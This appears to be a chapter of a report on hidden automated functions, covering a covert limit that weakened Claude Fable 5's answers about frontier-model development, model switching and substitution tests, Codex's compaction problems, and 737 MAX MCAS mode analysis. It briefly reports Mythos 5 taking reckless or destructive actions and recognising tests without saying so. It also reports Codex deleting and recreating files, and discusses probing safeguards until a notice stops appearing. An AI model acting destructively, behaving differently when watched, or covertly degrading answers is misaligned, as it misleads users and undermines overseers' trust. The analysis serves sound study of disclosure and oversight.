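OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to a thread on its community forum, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. Its safeguards for deployers work differently. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off access to its most capable models if suspicious activity passes a threshold, and requests then return an error labelled "cyber_policy". If a deployer has not given each customer a separate identifier, one customer's requests can cause the whole organisation to lose access. Losing access is a harsher effect than receiving answers from a weaker model, but the error cannot be mistaken for an ordinary answer.

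### The invisible limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry that triggered its classifiers went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic treated one other subject differently and explained this on page 13 of the 319-page system card, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* noted.

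Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the original passage. The trigger was a request aimed at developing frontier language models, meaning the most advanced ones. Anthropic's examples were systems for pretraining (the long first stage of training), infrastructure for training on many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful and would not tell the user. It listed three possible methods:

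- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small set of parameters instead of the whole model.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It pointed out that its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company added that it worried about speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was.

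Anyone who read page 13 could learn that the function existed, what it did and roughly what triggered it, but Anthropic had deliberately not included any indication of when it affected an answer. Even engineers who knew about the function could not tell whether it had weakened a particular answer, so they had reason to suspect any disappointing answer about training infrastructure. An engineer who had never heard of it would probably assume that a weakened answer was the best the model could do.

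The policy drew fierce criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert calling the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies had used safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Disclosing the restriction would not resolve Howard's objection, because he opposes the restriction itself.

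Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, as they did for the other subjects, and that users would see a notice every time. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. The company revised the system card on 11 June and noted the revision at the front.

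### Notices that stop at the deployer

A notice to a deployer may not reach the deployer's customers. In Anthropic's own apps, the company switches a flagged request to another model and tells the user. Through the main API, it blocks the request by default and returns a reason, and the deployer decides whether to retry with a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns deployers that a refusal arrives as a normal response, not as an error. Software that checks only for errors will miss it.

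A deployer that sets up an automatic retry can keep its product running without telling customers that a different model answered. Those customers are in much the same position as the SAS pilots, whose airline had the manufacturer's manual but had not given them the relevant page.

It can also be hard to work out what triggered a classifier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, and not only the latest message, so an innocent question can trigger a switch because of something the user did not write that day. The details also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, flagged biology requests to Fable 5 now go to Opus 5, a newer model than the one that received them in June.

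Before a test starts, evaluators have to decide whether to allow switches to a fallback model. Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a setting for this. With the setting on, a test can continue after a classifier declines a request, but the score may then partly reflect the fallback model's answers. With it off, the software records the refusal and usually the policy area behind it. Either choice is defensible, but evaluators need to state which one they made when they publish a score.

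### How much these functions change

Anthropic's system card allows an unusually clean comparison of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, lacks the safeguards on hacking. It scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests such as writing exploits. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers kept routing the work to that model. Somebody who tested only Fable 5 would badly underestimate what the underlying model could do.

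Functions with no security purpose can matter too. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex had got worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that OpenAI's Codex team had investigated and found several small causes rather than one large one. One was compaction. When a conversation has nearly filled the context window, the software asks the model to summarise the conversation, clears the original text and starts again from the summary. This lets people continue without opening a new session, but the model loses anything the summary leaves out.

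The team's tests confirmed that Codex performed worse with more compactions in a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning that long conversations and repeated compactions could make the model less accurate. Users could already start a new conversation, but they had less reason to before the warning.

The investigation also showed how much other software lay between a request and the model. The team had removed more than 60 feature flags, the kind of setting that started Power Peg at Knight Capital, and was removing another 80. It had seen no immediate sign of the problem in its own use of Codex, and it moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as outside users for the investigation.

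The handling of long conversations can also make test scores hard to compare. Suppose the same model scores 60 percent on a long test with basic software around it, and 90 percent with software that keeps better track of earlier steps. The difference of 30 percentage points comes entirely from the software. A deployer who read only the higher score and built a product without that software could get much worse results than expected.

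### Testing for a substituted model

An operator who suspects that a provider has switched models can check the model name in the logs, as the Codex subscriber did. This works only if the provider reports the name honestly and the new model has a different name. The check would not have revealed Fable 5's original limit, because the answers still came from Fable 5.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for whether an interface is running the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends a set of prompts to both many times and collects the answers. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the tester cannot simply check whether they match. The test assesses whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

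To do this, the tester needs a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages (in its squared form):

*discrepancy = similarity within the interface's answers + similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups*

Suppose answers within each group have an average similarity of 0.30, but answers from different groups only 0.24. The discrepancy is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. If both groups came from the same model, it should be close to zero. To check whether 0.12 could be chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the discrepancy, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce a discrepancy that large, the tester concludes that the interface is serving something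 different.

With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about 77 percent of the time (its median power). Gao and her co-authors tried it on 31 commercial interfaces that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A provider may compress a model to save money or change it for some other reason, so this does not prove that anyone cheated, but customers would not have known about the change.

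Later work has been less encouraging. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that text-only tests struggle to detect a substituted model if the change is subtle or the provider makes it on only some requests. Tests that use the probabilities a model assigns to each word are stronger, but many providers do not release those probabilities.

The functions described above also act only on certain requests, which makes them hard to detect. If a function affects 0.03 percent of traffic, a tester who sends 1,000 typical requests has about a one in four chance of triggering it at least once. The tester has to guess the trigger and write prompts to match. Even then, an outsider who tested Fable 5 had no unrestricted copy to compare it with. A switch that applies to whole accounts is easier to detect, because the tester can send identical prompts from two accounts.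 Testers would not need to do any of this if the provider disclosed the function.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic said it made Fable 5's limit invisible so that it could release the model quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until the notice stops appearing, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to build. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said also meant very few false positives.

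The usual reply is that a company can disclose that a function exists and what it does without publishing the exact trigger. This answers most arguments for total silence, because knowing that a service screens for hacking does not help an attacker much to get past the screen. But it does not fully answer Anthropic's point, because a notice each time the function acts reveals a little about the trigger, and a patient enough attacker can work out the trigger from the notices alone.

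Visibility therefore has drawbacks, some of which fall on ordinary users. Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives after the change. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which mainly concerns its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who gets just past the boundary is still unlikely to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and a classifier it added that June flagged harmless coding requests even more often.

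Even so, the argument for an invisible limit looks weak in this case. Anthropic had used visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attacker could do great harm, and kept the invisible one for a risk whose severity it was unsure of. A false positive also harms the user more when it is invisible. A user who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may build on it instead of rephrasing the request, complaining or using another service. Users also cannot report false positives they cannot see, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether there really were very few.

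Secrecy also works best against the wrong people. A rival laboratory with money and expertise could compare Fable 5's answers with those of other models and might well notice that they were poor, while a student with one subscription probably would not. Companies can make probing difficult in other ways. OpenAI, for example, suspends access after repeated suspicious requests, which limits how often an attacker can try.

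Companies have a better case for withholding details of a classifier, such as its threshold or training examples, and for briefly delaying disclosure while they repair a weakness that attackers are already using. They can do both without passing off a deliberately weakened answer as a normal one.

### Learned behaviour

A model also does unexpected things that nobody programmed. It learns most of its behaviour in training, and its developer discovers much of that behaviour through testing or user reports.

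The Codex investigation found an example of each. Compaction was a written function, so OpenAI knew what triggered it and could explain it. The team also found reports that the model sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to edit it, which could lose the file if the model was interrupted between the two steps. No engineer had written a rule for this, so there was none to remove. OpenAI planned to train future models not to do it and, in the meantime, to add safeguards that limit risky sequences of edits.

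Developers can list the functions they have built, but for learned behaviour they can only report what they have found so far. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports such findings at length, including that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. It also reports signs that the model could recognise when it was being tested, without always mentioning this in its written reasoning. If a model behaves differently when tested, any list of its behaviour is less reliable.

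The boundary between a model and the functions around it is not always clear. Steering vectors and fine-tuning alter the model itself, but Anthropic would have decided when to apply them, so the limit on Fable 5 was still a function it could disclose. Classifiers and routers are often trained models too. OpenAI keeps training its GPT-5 router on signals such as when users switch models, so even its engineers may not be able to predict exactly which messages it will send to another model. But they know that the router exists and which models it can choose, and they can tell users both.

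## Checking an operator's knowledge against the machine

Operators who are told that a function exists may still need to know more about it, but no manual can describe everything a complicated machine does. In the early 2000s, Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and Asaf Degani, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed a way to determine how much operators need to know. They compared a complete description of the machine with a description of what its operator knows, and looked for places where the operator's knowledge would lead to a wrong prediction.

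According to Heymann and Degani's *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, designers had been making these choices by intuition and then relying on costly simulations and testing to catch mistakes. Heymann and Degani wanted displays and manuals to be as short as possible while still being correct.

### The machine, the task and the operator

A machine model lists the states a machine can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, use the example of a reading lamp whose switch should move it between two states, off and on. If a latch inside the switch fails to catch, the lamp stays off. The user cannot see the latch, so they can't predict whether a press will turn the lamp on, even though the lamp follows fixed rules. Engineers call it non-determinism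 when the same action, in what looks like the same state, can have different results.

The operator's model has the same form as the machine's model but fewer states. An analyst writes it from the manual, the training and the displays, so it represents what a diligent operator could know, which may be more than real operators know.

The task requirement divides the machine's states into classes. The operator must be able to tell the classes apart but may ignore differences between states in the same class. A common requirement is that the operator should always know which mode the machine is in and which it will enter next.

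Heymann and Degani illustrate this with a vehicle gearbox that has low, medium and high gears. Each gear contains two or three torque levels, making eight states in all. The driver changes gear with a lever, and the gearbox changes torque level by itself. Although the driver only has to keep track of the gear, a driver who sees only the current gear on the display can't always tell which gear comes next. Pushing the lever up from low gear leads to medium from the first two torque levels and to high from the third.

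### Running the two models side by side

The check starts both models in matching states and then feeds them the same events. Each event moves the machine model to its next state. If the operator can see the event, the operator's model changes state too. If the operator can see only that one of several events has happened, the operator's model changes in the same way whichever one it was. If the event is invisible, the operator's model stays in its current state. A computer can follow every possible sequence this way and record each pair of states that the two models reach together.

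Some of these pairs reveal a fault:

- **Wrong state.** The operator believes the machine is in one class of states when it is in another. Heymann and Degani call this an error state.
- **Missing transition.** The machine makes a change that the operator can see, but the operator's model does not contain it. They call this a blocking state.
- **Unavailable transition.** The operator's model includes a change that the machine will not make. The two researchers describe this fault in related work.

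If the search finds none of these, the operator's model is adequate for that task, though it may be inadequate for another. The check covers only what information the operator gets and when, so a display that passes can still be hard to read.

### Finding the smallest adequate model

The same approach can produce an operator's model from scratch. The analyst starts by assuming that the operator can treat all the states in a class as one, and then looks for reasons to separate them:

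1. Mark every pair of states that belong to different classes.
2. Take each unmarked pair and try every event the operator can see or cause. If an event leads from the two states to a pair that is already marked, mark this pair as well.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more marks.
4. Combine the unmarked states into as few groups as possible, making sure that each event leads from one whole group into another.

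Each group becomes one state in the operator's model. If there is more than one smallest solution, the designer can choose the one that is easiest to explain. Degani and Heymann (2007), in *Toward Automatic Generation of User Interfaces*, treat the result as the foundation of the interface because it determines which modes and changes the interface has to include.

A well-chosen display gives the operator less to remember. In the gearbox's low gear, the third torque level has to be kept separate from the other two because moving the lever has a different result there. The first two can be combined if the display changes only when the gearbox enters the third level. If it shows only that the torque level has gone up by one, the change from first to second looks the same as the change from second to third, so the driver has to tell all three levels apart and keep count.

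### A trim system with MCAS missing from the pilot's model

The following example is an illustration made for this text, and is much simpler than the real trim system. A pilot is flying by hand with the flaps in, and a faulty sensor is giving a high angle of attack. The machine model has five states:

- The stabilizer is at rest.
- Speed Trim is moving it nose-down.
- MCAS is moving it nose-down.
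- MCAS is waiting for five seconds after the pilot has used the trim switch.
- The cutout switches have disconnected the motor.

The pilot has never heard of MCAS and has a mental model of the trim system with only three states: at rest, trimming nose-down and cut out. The pilot can see the trim wheels turning but not which system is turning them. The task requires the pilot to know whether the stabilizer is moving and whether it will still be moving after the pilot's next action.

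| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Pilot expects | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | Speed Trim starts | Speed Trim, nose-down | Trimming | Yes |
| Speed Trim, nose-down | Pilot pulls the column | At rest | At rest | Yes |
| At rest | MCAS starts | MCAS, nose-down | Trimming | Yes |
| MCAS, nose-down | Pilot pulls the column | MCAS, nose-down | At rest | **No** |
| MCAS, nose-down | Pilot taps the trim switch | MCAS waiting | At rest | Yes |
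| MCAS waiting | Five seconds pass | MCAS, nose-down | Trimming | Yes |
| MCAS, nose-down | Pilot uses the cutout switches | Cut out | Cut out | Yes |

The rule "pull the column and the trim stops" fails in the fourth row because the transition the pilot expects is unavailable. After pulling the column, the pilot believes the stabilizer has stopped when it is still moving. A glance at the trim wheels would correct that belief but would not explain why the column did not stop them.

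The check never reveals a transition missing from the pilot's model, because the pilot already knows that the trim can start by itself. Each time MCAS restarts, the pilot can mistake it for Speed Trim. The example ignores their difference in speed. The pilot's model therefore fits most of what MCAS does, which makes the missing function harder to notice.

The procedure for finding the smallest model also gives the smallest repair to this one. The Speed Trim and MCAS states belong to the same class because the stabilizer is moving in both, but the pilot has to tell them apart because pulling the column stops Speed Trim and not MCAS. The waiting state can be combined with the state of rest, since the stabilizer is stationary in both and the same visible events have the same results. The repaired model therefore has four states, one more than before. The extra state is useful only if the pilot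 also has an indication of which system is trimming. The manual could cover it in one sentence: if the MCAS light is on, pulling the column will not stop the trim.

A stricter requirement needs a larger model. If pilots must also know whether the trim is about to start again, they have to distinguish waiting from rest, and the manual has to mention the five-second wait. That information could have helped the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The method cannot determine which requirement is right, so somebody who understands the pilot's job has to choose it.

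Another repair, which needs no light, would be for the manual to tell pilots never to rely on the column to stop the trim, and to use the trim switches and then the cutout switches whichever system is acting. Those actions work in both states, so pilots would not have to tell the states apart. This is the argument for giving operators only a procedure. It is logically sound here, but it has a practical weakness, because pilots would have to unlearn a habit that had worked on the previous 737.

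### The real 737 trim system

Barshi and colleagues drew state diagrams of the trim systems on the 737 NG and the original 737 MAX. They used the NG diagram to represent the beliefs of a pilot moving to the MAX. This is a sensible shortcut because such a pilot would expect the two aircraft to behave alike. Comparing the diagrams revealed the same problem with the column as in the example above.

They found two other weaknesses. First, pulling or pushing the column always stopped the motor if it was moving the stabilizer nose-up, but pulling did not always stop it from moving nose-down. They thought this asymmetry would confuse pilots even if a display showed that MCAS was acting, so an MCAS light would not have fully fixed the problem. Second, nothing warned pilots when repeated activations had added up to more than they could hold against. Boeing's redesign after the crashes addressed this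 by allowing only one activation.

The diagrams also show a difference in the cutout switches, which the researchers do not discuss. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim. On the NG, one switch disconnected only the automatic trim, which would have let a pilot stop MCAS and still use the trim switches on the control wheel. Comparing the two aircraft could evidently have alerted whoever wrote the differences training to this difference as well as the one in the column.

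Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, acknowledge that they did their analysis after the two crashes, which made the fault easier to find, but they argue that designers could use the method while an aircraft is still in development. That seems right in this case, because Boeing's engineers had deliberately changed the switching at the base of the column and so had all the information they needed for the fourth row of the table. They could have seen that pulling the column would have different results at different times without foreseeing a faulty sensor. Barshi and colleagues suggest that designers could then have closed this gap in pilots' knowledge with a prominent display, an alert or better training.

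The comparison also avoids the dispute over whether MCAS was a new function or part of Speed Trim. Pilots need separate descriptions of two functions if an action stops one but not the other.

### Rushby's search for an altitude surprise

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, made the same kind of comparison with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach and tests whether a stated rule always holds. If the rule fails, the program prints the steps that led to the failure. In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors* (2001), he proposed writing down plausible mental models and calculating where the system's behaviour differs from them. He regarded each difference as a possible automation surprise and a sign that the design might need improving.

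Rushby tried the method on the autopilot of the MD-88, a close relative of the MD-81 that crashed in Sweden. A pilot who wants to climb to a new altitude and level off there sets the altitude, which arms a function called altitude capture. The surprise then develops in a few steps:

1. As the aircraft nears the chosen altitude, the autopilot switches by itself into capture mode and begins to level off. Capture is now under way, so it is no longer armed.
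2. The pilot adjusts the rate of climb, which takes the autopilot out of capture mode and back into a climb.
3. Nothing arms capture again, and the aircraft flies through the altitude.

The pilot believes that once altitude capture is armed, the aircraft will level off at the chosen altitude. Rushby gave a model checker a simple model of that belief and a model of the autopilot, and it found a sequence in which the two conflicted. The conflict arises when the pilot adjusts the climb after capture is no longer armed, although the same adjustment is harmless a few seconds earlier.

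Researchers already knew about this surprise from simulator flights, so Rushby's result showed only that the method could find a known problem. It is still useful evidence, because the checker needed only the two models and the rule, without anyone specifying which buttons to press or when. An instructor trying out scenarios in a simulator might easily miss a problem that appears only in the few seconds after capture begins.

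Rushby also takes a slightly different approach from Heymann and Degani, who ask what an operator needs to know. He starts with what an operator might plausibly believe, including beliefs that are too simple. This suits operators like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's 1993 experiment.

### What the check can miss

All these results depend on the machine model. Heymann and Degani treat it as "given and beyond dispute", which is reasonable for a mathematical method but optimistic about real organisations. If an analyst had modelled the MAX's trim system from the pilots' manual, both models would have omitted MCAS and the check would have found no mismatch. Knight Capital's staff would probably have left Power Peg out of any diagram of their router in 2012, because they thought of it as dead code. The check finds functions hidden from operators but known to whoever writes the machine model. To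 find forgotten ones, the analyst has to work from the installed code or wiring.

Small mistakes in the machine model also matter. One version of Barshi and colleagues' paper describes MCAS as pausing for five seconds after each movement and then acting again by itself. The published version correctly describes the five seconds as following a pilot's use of the trim switches. A check based on the first description would have missed the danger of tapping the switches too briefly.

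Analysts can also leave out equipment faults. A model of the 737's autothrottle in which the radio altimeters always work would not include the behavior that surprised the Turkish Airlines crew. To include it, the model would need a state in which the left altimeter is wrong but marks its reading as usable. Similarly, a model of a single solar inverter would not show what happens when thousands respond to the same dip in voltage.

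Adding such details makes the number of states grow very quickly. Thirty independent yes-or-no settings have more than a billion combinations. The 80 feature flags that OpenAI's Codex team still planned to remove would have about a million billion billion. Many combinations can never occur, and model checkers have ways to avoid examining each one separately, but analysts usually still have to simplify the model. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, therefore describe the technique as proving things about "an appropriately scaled model" of a system. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, had to revise their first models of a pump that lets hospital patients control their own pain relief, because the models were too large for the checker. The value of a proof about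 a simplified model depends on what the analysts left out, and a function that seems minor is an obvious candidate for omission.

People are harder to model than machines because, as Barshi and colleagues point out, stress, fatigue and lack of practice erode what operators know. A pilot who learned the four-state model in a classroom may revert to a three-state model when the stick shaker activates. The check can show that a manual contains enough information, but tests with real operators are needed to find out whether they remember it and use it in time.

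The behaviour of a learned system such as a language model comes from billions of numbers, and nobody can reduce it to a short list of states and transitions that an operator could learn. Testers have to rely on samples of the model's answers, as in the statistical comparisons of commercial interfaces. However, the software around a model can often be described by a short list of states and transitions. For example, an analyst could represent a service that sometimes switches to a weaker model as two states, one for each model, with a switch possible on any request. If users had to know which model answered, the check would find a fault unless the service notified them of each switch.

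### Counting functions instead of tracing them

Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, proposes scoring automated systems with counts rather than state models. Two of the scores are relevant to hidden functions. Component Interaction Balance is the number of components the operator can see or use divided by the number of automatic interactions behind them, and should be close to 1. Feedback Efficiency is the share of automatic interactions that give the operator direct feedback.

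The scores are much easier to calculate than a full comparison of models, but the MAX's trim system shows what they can leave out. Three automatic systems could move the stabilizer: the autopilot, Speed Trim and MCAS. If the trim wheels count as the only visible component, the balance is 1 divided by 3, or 0.33, compared with 0.5 on the NG. That drop would at least prompt someone to ask what had been added. But all three systems turned the wheels, so each gave the pilot direct feedback, and Feedback Efficiency would be the maximum of 1 even though the feedback was the same for all three.

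It is doubtful that such a benchmark could have diagnosed the MAX's problems in advance, although Hora de Carvalho believes it could have. In his account of the crashes, the pilots lacked knowledge of the cutout switches, but the procedure for a runaway stabilizer already covered them. He calls the benchmark hypothetical in his subtitle, and its counts give a trivial function the same weight as one that can overpower the pilot. The counts may be useful mainly because calculating them requires someone to list every automatic function, and an analyst needs the same list to write a machine model.

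## Design practices and disclosure duties

Eight practices would have exposed most of these functions or limited the damage they did. Designers can list every automated control function, classify each one by what it can do, tell operators about it, and show when it acts or fails. They can make the way to override a function match what operators already do, and review the manual when the function changes. They can also test the function with unbriefed operators and delete unused code. American aviation law and the European Union's AI Act require some of these practices, but much of the required information goes to a regulator or a customer, who may not pass it on to the operator.

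### Listing and classifying functions

To make a useful list of automated functions, designers start from the outputs that matter to safety, such as the position of an aircraft's stabilizer or the number of orders leaving a trading firm. Under each output, they write down every function that can change it without an operator's command, along with that function's trigger, inputs, authority and override. On the 737 MAX, the entry for the stabilizer would have listed the autopilot, Speed Trim and MCAS together.

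After the crashes, Boeing prepared a single safety analysis of the whole Speed Trim system and everything connected to it. The FAA said this let its staff trace the systems in one document instead of several at once. In the original certification, Boeing had split the documents on MCAS between two plans.

The list of automated functions, like a machine model, has to be based on the installed code and wiring. A list based on the manuals will miss forgotten functions such as Power Peg.

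Classification should depend on a function's authority and the effect of its failure, regardless of the older function it grew out of. Whoever classifies the function should assume that it acts on a false input, at a bad moment and as often as the design allows, while the operator responds as operators usually do. Under those assumptions, MCAS is not a small addition to Speed Trim, because its repeated stabilizer movements could add up to more than the elevators could counter. For equipment that exists in large numbers, such as solar inverters, the classifier should assume that every unit acts at once.

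### Telling operators what a function does

Operators need to know that a function exists, what triggers it, what it does and how to stop it. This need not take much space. An illustrative entry for the original MCAS takes fewer than 70 words:

> MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down if the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. A faulty sensor can also trigger it. Your trim switches stop it, but it can start again five seconds after you release them. Pulling the control column does not stop it. Restore normal trim with the switches, then move both cutout switches to CUTOUT.

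A pilot on Lion Air flight 610 who remembered even half of an entry describing the function would have had an explanation for the repeated trim and a reason to leave the flaps extended. An engineer writing that entry would have had to state that a faulty sensor could trigger the function and that the function could then start again, and might well have asked why it was designed that way.

A manual's description of an automated function also has to reach the operators. McDonnell Douglas described Automatic Thrust Restoration in two manuals, but SAS left it out of the handbook its pilots used. A manufacturer can reduce the risk of such omissions by marking the entries that an airline must keep when it adapts a manual.

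### The warning light that Boeing dropped

Early in the design, Boeing's engineers considered a warning light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. A preliminary design memo of 8 November 2012 contains a mock-up of the light on the flight control panel. The memo became public at an October 2019 hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

John Hamilton, the airliner division's chief engineer, told the committee that Boeing deleted the light because "the functionality was incorporated into the speed trim fail light". According to notes from a May 2014 meeting, somebody asked whether a failure needed a light at all, since "after all, what would the crew do?" The notes also mention the option of using the existing SPEED TRIM FAIL light, but add that the speed trim system was "not all that reliable". If so, pilots might have mistaken an MCAS failure for a familiar,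 minor fault in the speed trim system.

The planned light, labelled MCAS, would have shown every MAX pilot that the function existed. It would not have warned the crews on the accident flights, because it was meant to indicate that MCAS had failed to activate, and on those flights MCAS activated when it should not have. According to the FAA, each crew alert on the 737 has its own checklist or manoeuvre in the quick reference handbook. Boeing would therefore have had to give pilots information about MCAS, and would have found it much harder to remove the function from their manual two years later.

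It is fair to ask what the crew would do in response to any new cockpit light. If MCAS fails to act, they may have nothing to do except avoid steep turns and stalls, which airline pilots do anyway, but if it acts wrongly, they have a great deal to do. A function with enough authority to cause trouble therefore needs to indicate when it is acting as well as when it has failed. On the MAX, only the trim wheels showed that MCAS was acting.

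### MCAS after the redesign

The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded until November 2020, when it approved a new version of MCAS. The aircraft still needed the function because without it the control column would feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. Boeing changed what MCAS could do and how easily a false reading could trigger it.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One angle-of-attack vane | Both vanes |
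| Vanes more than 5.5 degrees apart | No check | MCAS and Speed Trim switch off for the rest of the flight |
| Movements while the measured angle stays high | One after each use of the trim switches | One, up to 2.5 degrees in total |
| Accumulated movement | No limit | Stops while the pilot can still control pitch with the column |
| Pilot's trim switches | Stop MCAS, then reset it | Pause MCAS without resetting it |
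| Pulling the column | Does not stop MCAS | Does not stop MCAS |
| AOA DISAGREE alert | Only with the optional gauge | On every aircraft |

Boeing set the threshold at 5.5 degrees because two working vanes can differ by a few degrees, partly from ordinary differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The vanes differed by much more than that on the two Lion Air flights and the Ethiopian Airlines flight, so the new comparison would have disabled MCAS on all three.

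A vane with a smaller error could still pass. The software therefore uses the middle value of the two current readings and its own previous result. If the vanes read 4 and 9 degrees and the previous result was 5, it uses 5. This keeps the result from swinging back and forth when one vane's reading does.

If a false reading triggers MCAS, limiting it to a single activation limits the harm. Suppose MCAS is due to move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot interrupts it with the trim switch after one degree. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS can move the stabilizer at most another 1.5 degrees, and only if the measured angle of attack is still rising. It cannot activate again until that angle has dropped well below the threshold. The five-second wait before MCAS could reactivate is gone, so pilots no longer have to know about it.

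The redesigned MCAS can still operate on a single vane. If the electronics detect a broken sensor circuit, it continues with the other vane. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because even then MCAS would make only one movement.

The FAA found a very unlikely computer fault that could move the stabilizer and that pilots would have had to correct promptly. It decided that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. Each flight control computer therefore now also checks the other's trim commands, and takes over if they differ for a total of one second.

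When MCAS works normally, a pilot still sees only the trim wheels turning, as before. The missing indication matters much less now that MCAS can no longer overpower the elevators, and limiting a function's authority is often a better remedy than explaining it. But a manufacturer can't always limit it, because a function meant to prevent a disaster may need a lot of authority to work.

### Overrides and habits

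When surprised, people do what has worked before. On earlier 737s, pulling the column stopped the trim, so MAX pilots pulled. The SAS captain pulled back a thrust lever while the autothrottle was still on. British train drivers followed their control centre's instruction to reset the battery, but the trains' software no longer accepted that reset. Designers can list what operators usually do when an output moves unexpectedly and check whether each action still works with the new function. If one doesn't, they can either make it work again or train operators in the exception.

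Boeing could not restore the old behaviour of the column, in which pulling back stopped automatic nose-down trim, because MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling. Pulling still does not stop MCAS after the redesign, but a pilot who pulls out of habit and does nothing else can now keep control.

Boeing also kept the cutout switches as they were. In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), experts from outside the original certification considered whether pilots should again be able to turn off the automatic trim while keeping their own electric trim, as on the previous 737. They recommended no change because the current checklists never call for using the switches separately, and a pilot who improvised might make matters worse. This argument is reasonable for the new MCAS but would have been a poor one for the old version, which could leave pilots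 turning a stiff trim wheel by hand.

### Reopening the manual and the training

Any change to a function's trigger, inputs, authority or override should reopen the decisions about its manual entry and training, and anyone who asks to remove an entry should have to check the request against the current design. This rule would have caught Boeing's request to delete MCAS from the manual, because the request described a version of MCAS that Boeing's managers had just replaced.

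The FAA's pilot training board tested an early version of the revised MCAS software in simulators and concluded that pilots needed classroom instruction on MCAS but no flight training. The board made that conclusion conditional on the software staying the same. Boeing then modified the software several times, so the FAA repeated the evaluation in September 2020 with the Brazilian, Canadian and European regulators. This time they also required simulator sessions.

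In those sessions pilots experience MCAS acting as they approach a stall, and they correct a runaway stabilizer with the manual wheel. They also practise a take-off with a falsely high angle-of-attack reading. The ground course explains what MCAS does and when it operates.

Boeing wrote or revised eight checklists for the flight manual. The runaway stabilizer checklist now applies to uncommanded movement that is continuous or "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions". The second condition covers the stop-start movement that the Lion Air crews experienced. The checklist also tells pilots to control their airspeed, because the manual trim wheel is easier to turn at lower speeds.

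The advisory board also found that the runaway checklist did not explain that the manual trim wheel could be heavy and might need both pilots. The first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had tried the wheel and reported that it was not working. Boeing already had notes about the heavy wheel in a different checklist, for trim that had stopped working, and added them to the runaway checklist after the board asked.

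### Testing with crews who do not know what is coming

Boeing's original simulator tests used test pilots and left out the other alerts that a failed vane sets off. Unlike those tests, trials with ordinary crews who have not been told which fault to expect measure whether the crews recognise the problem at all.

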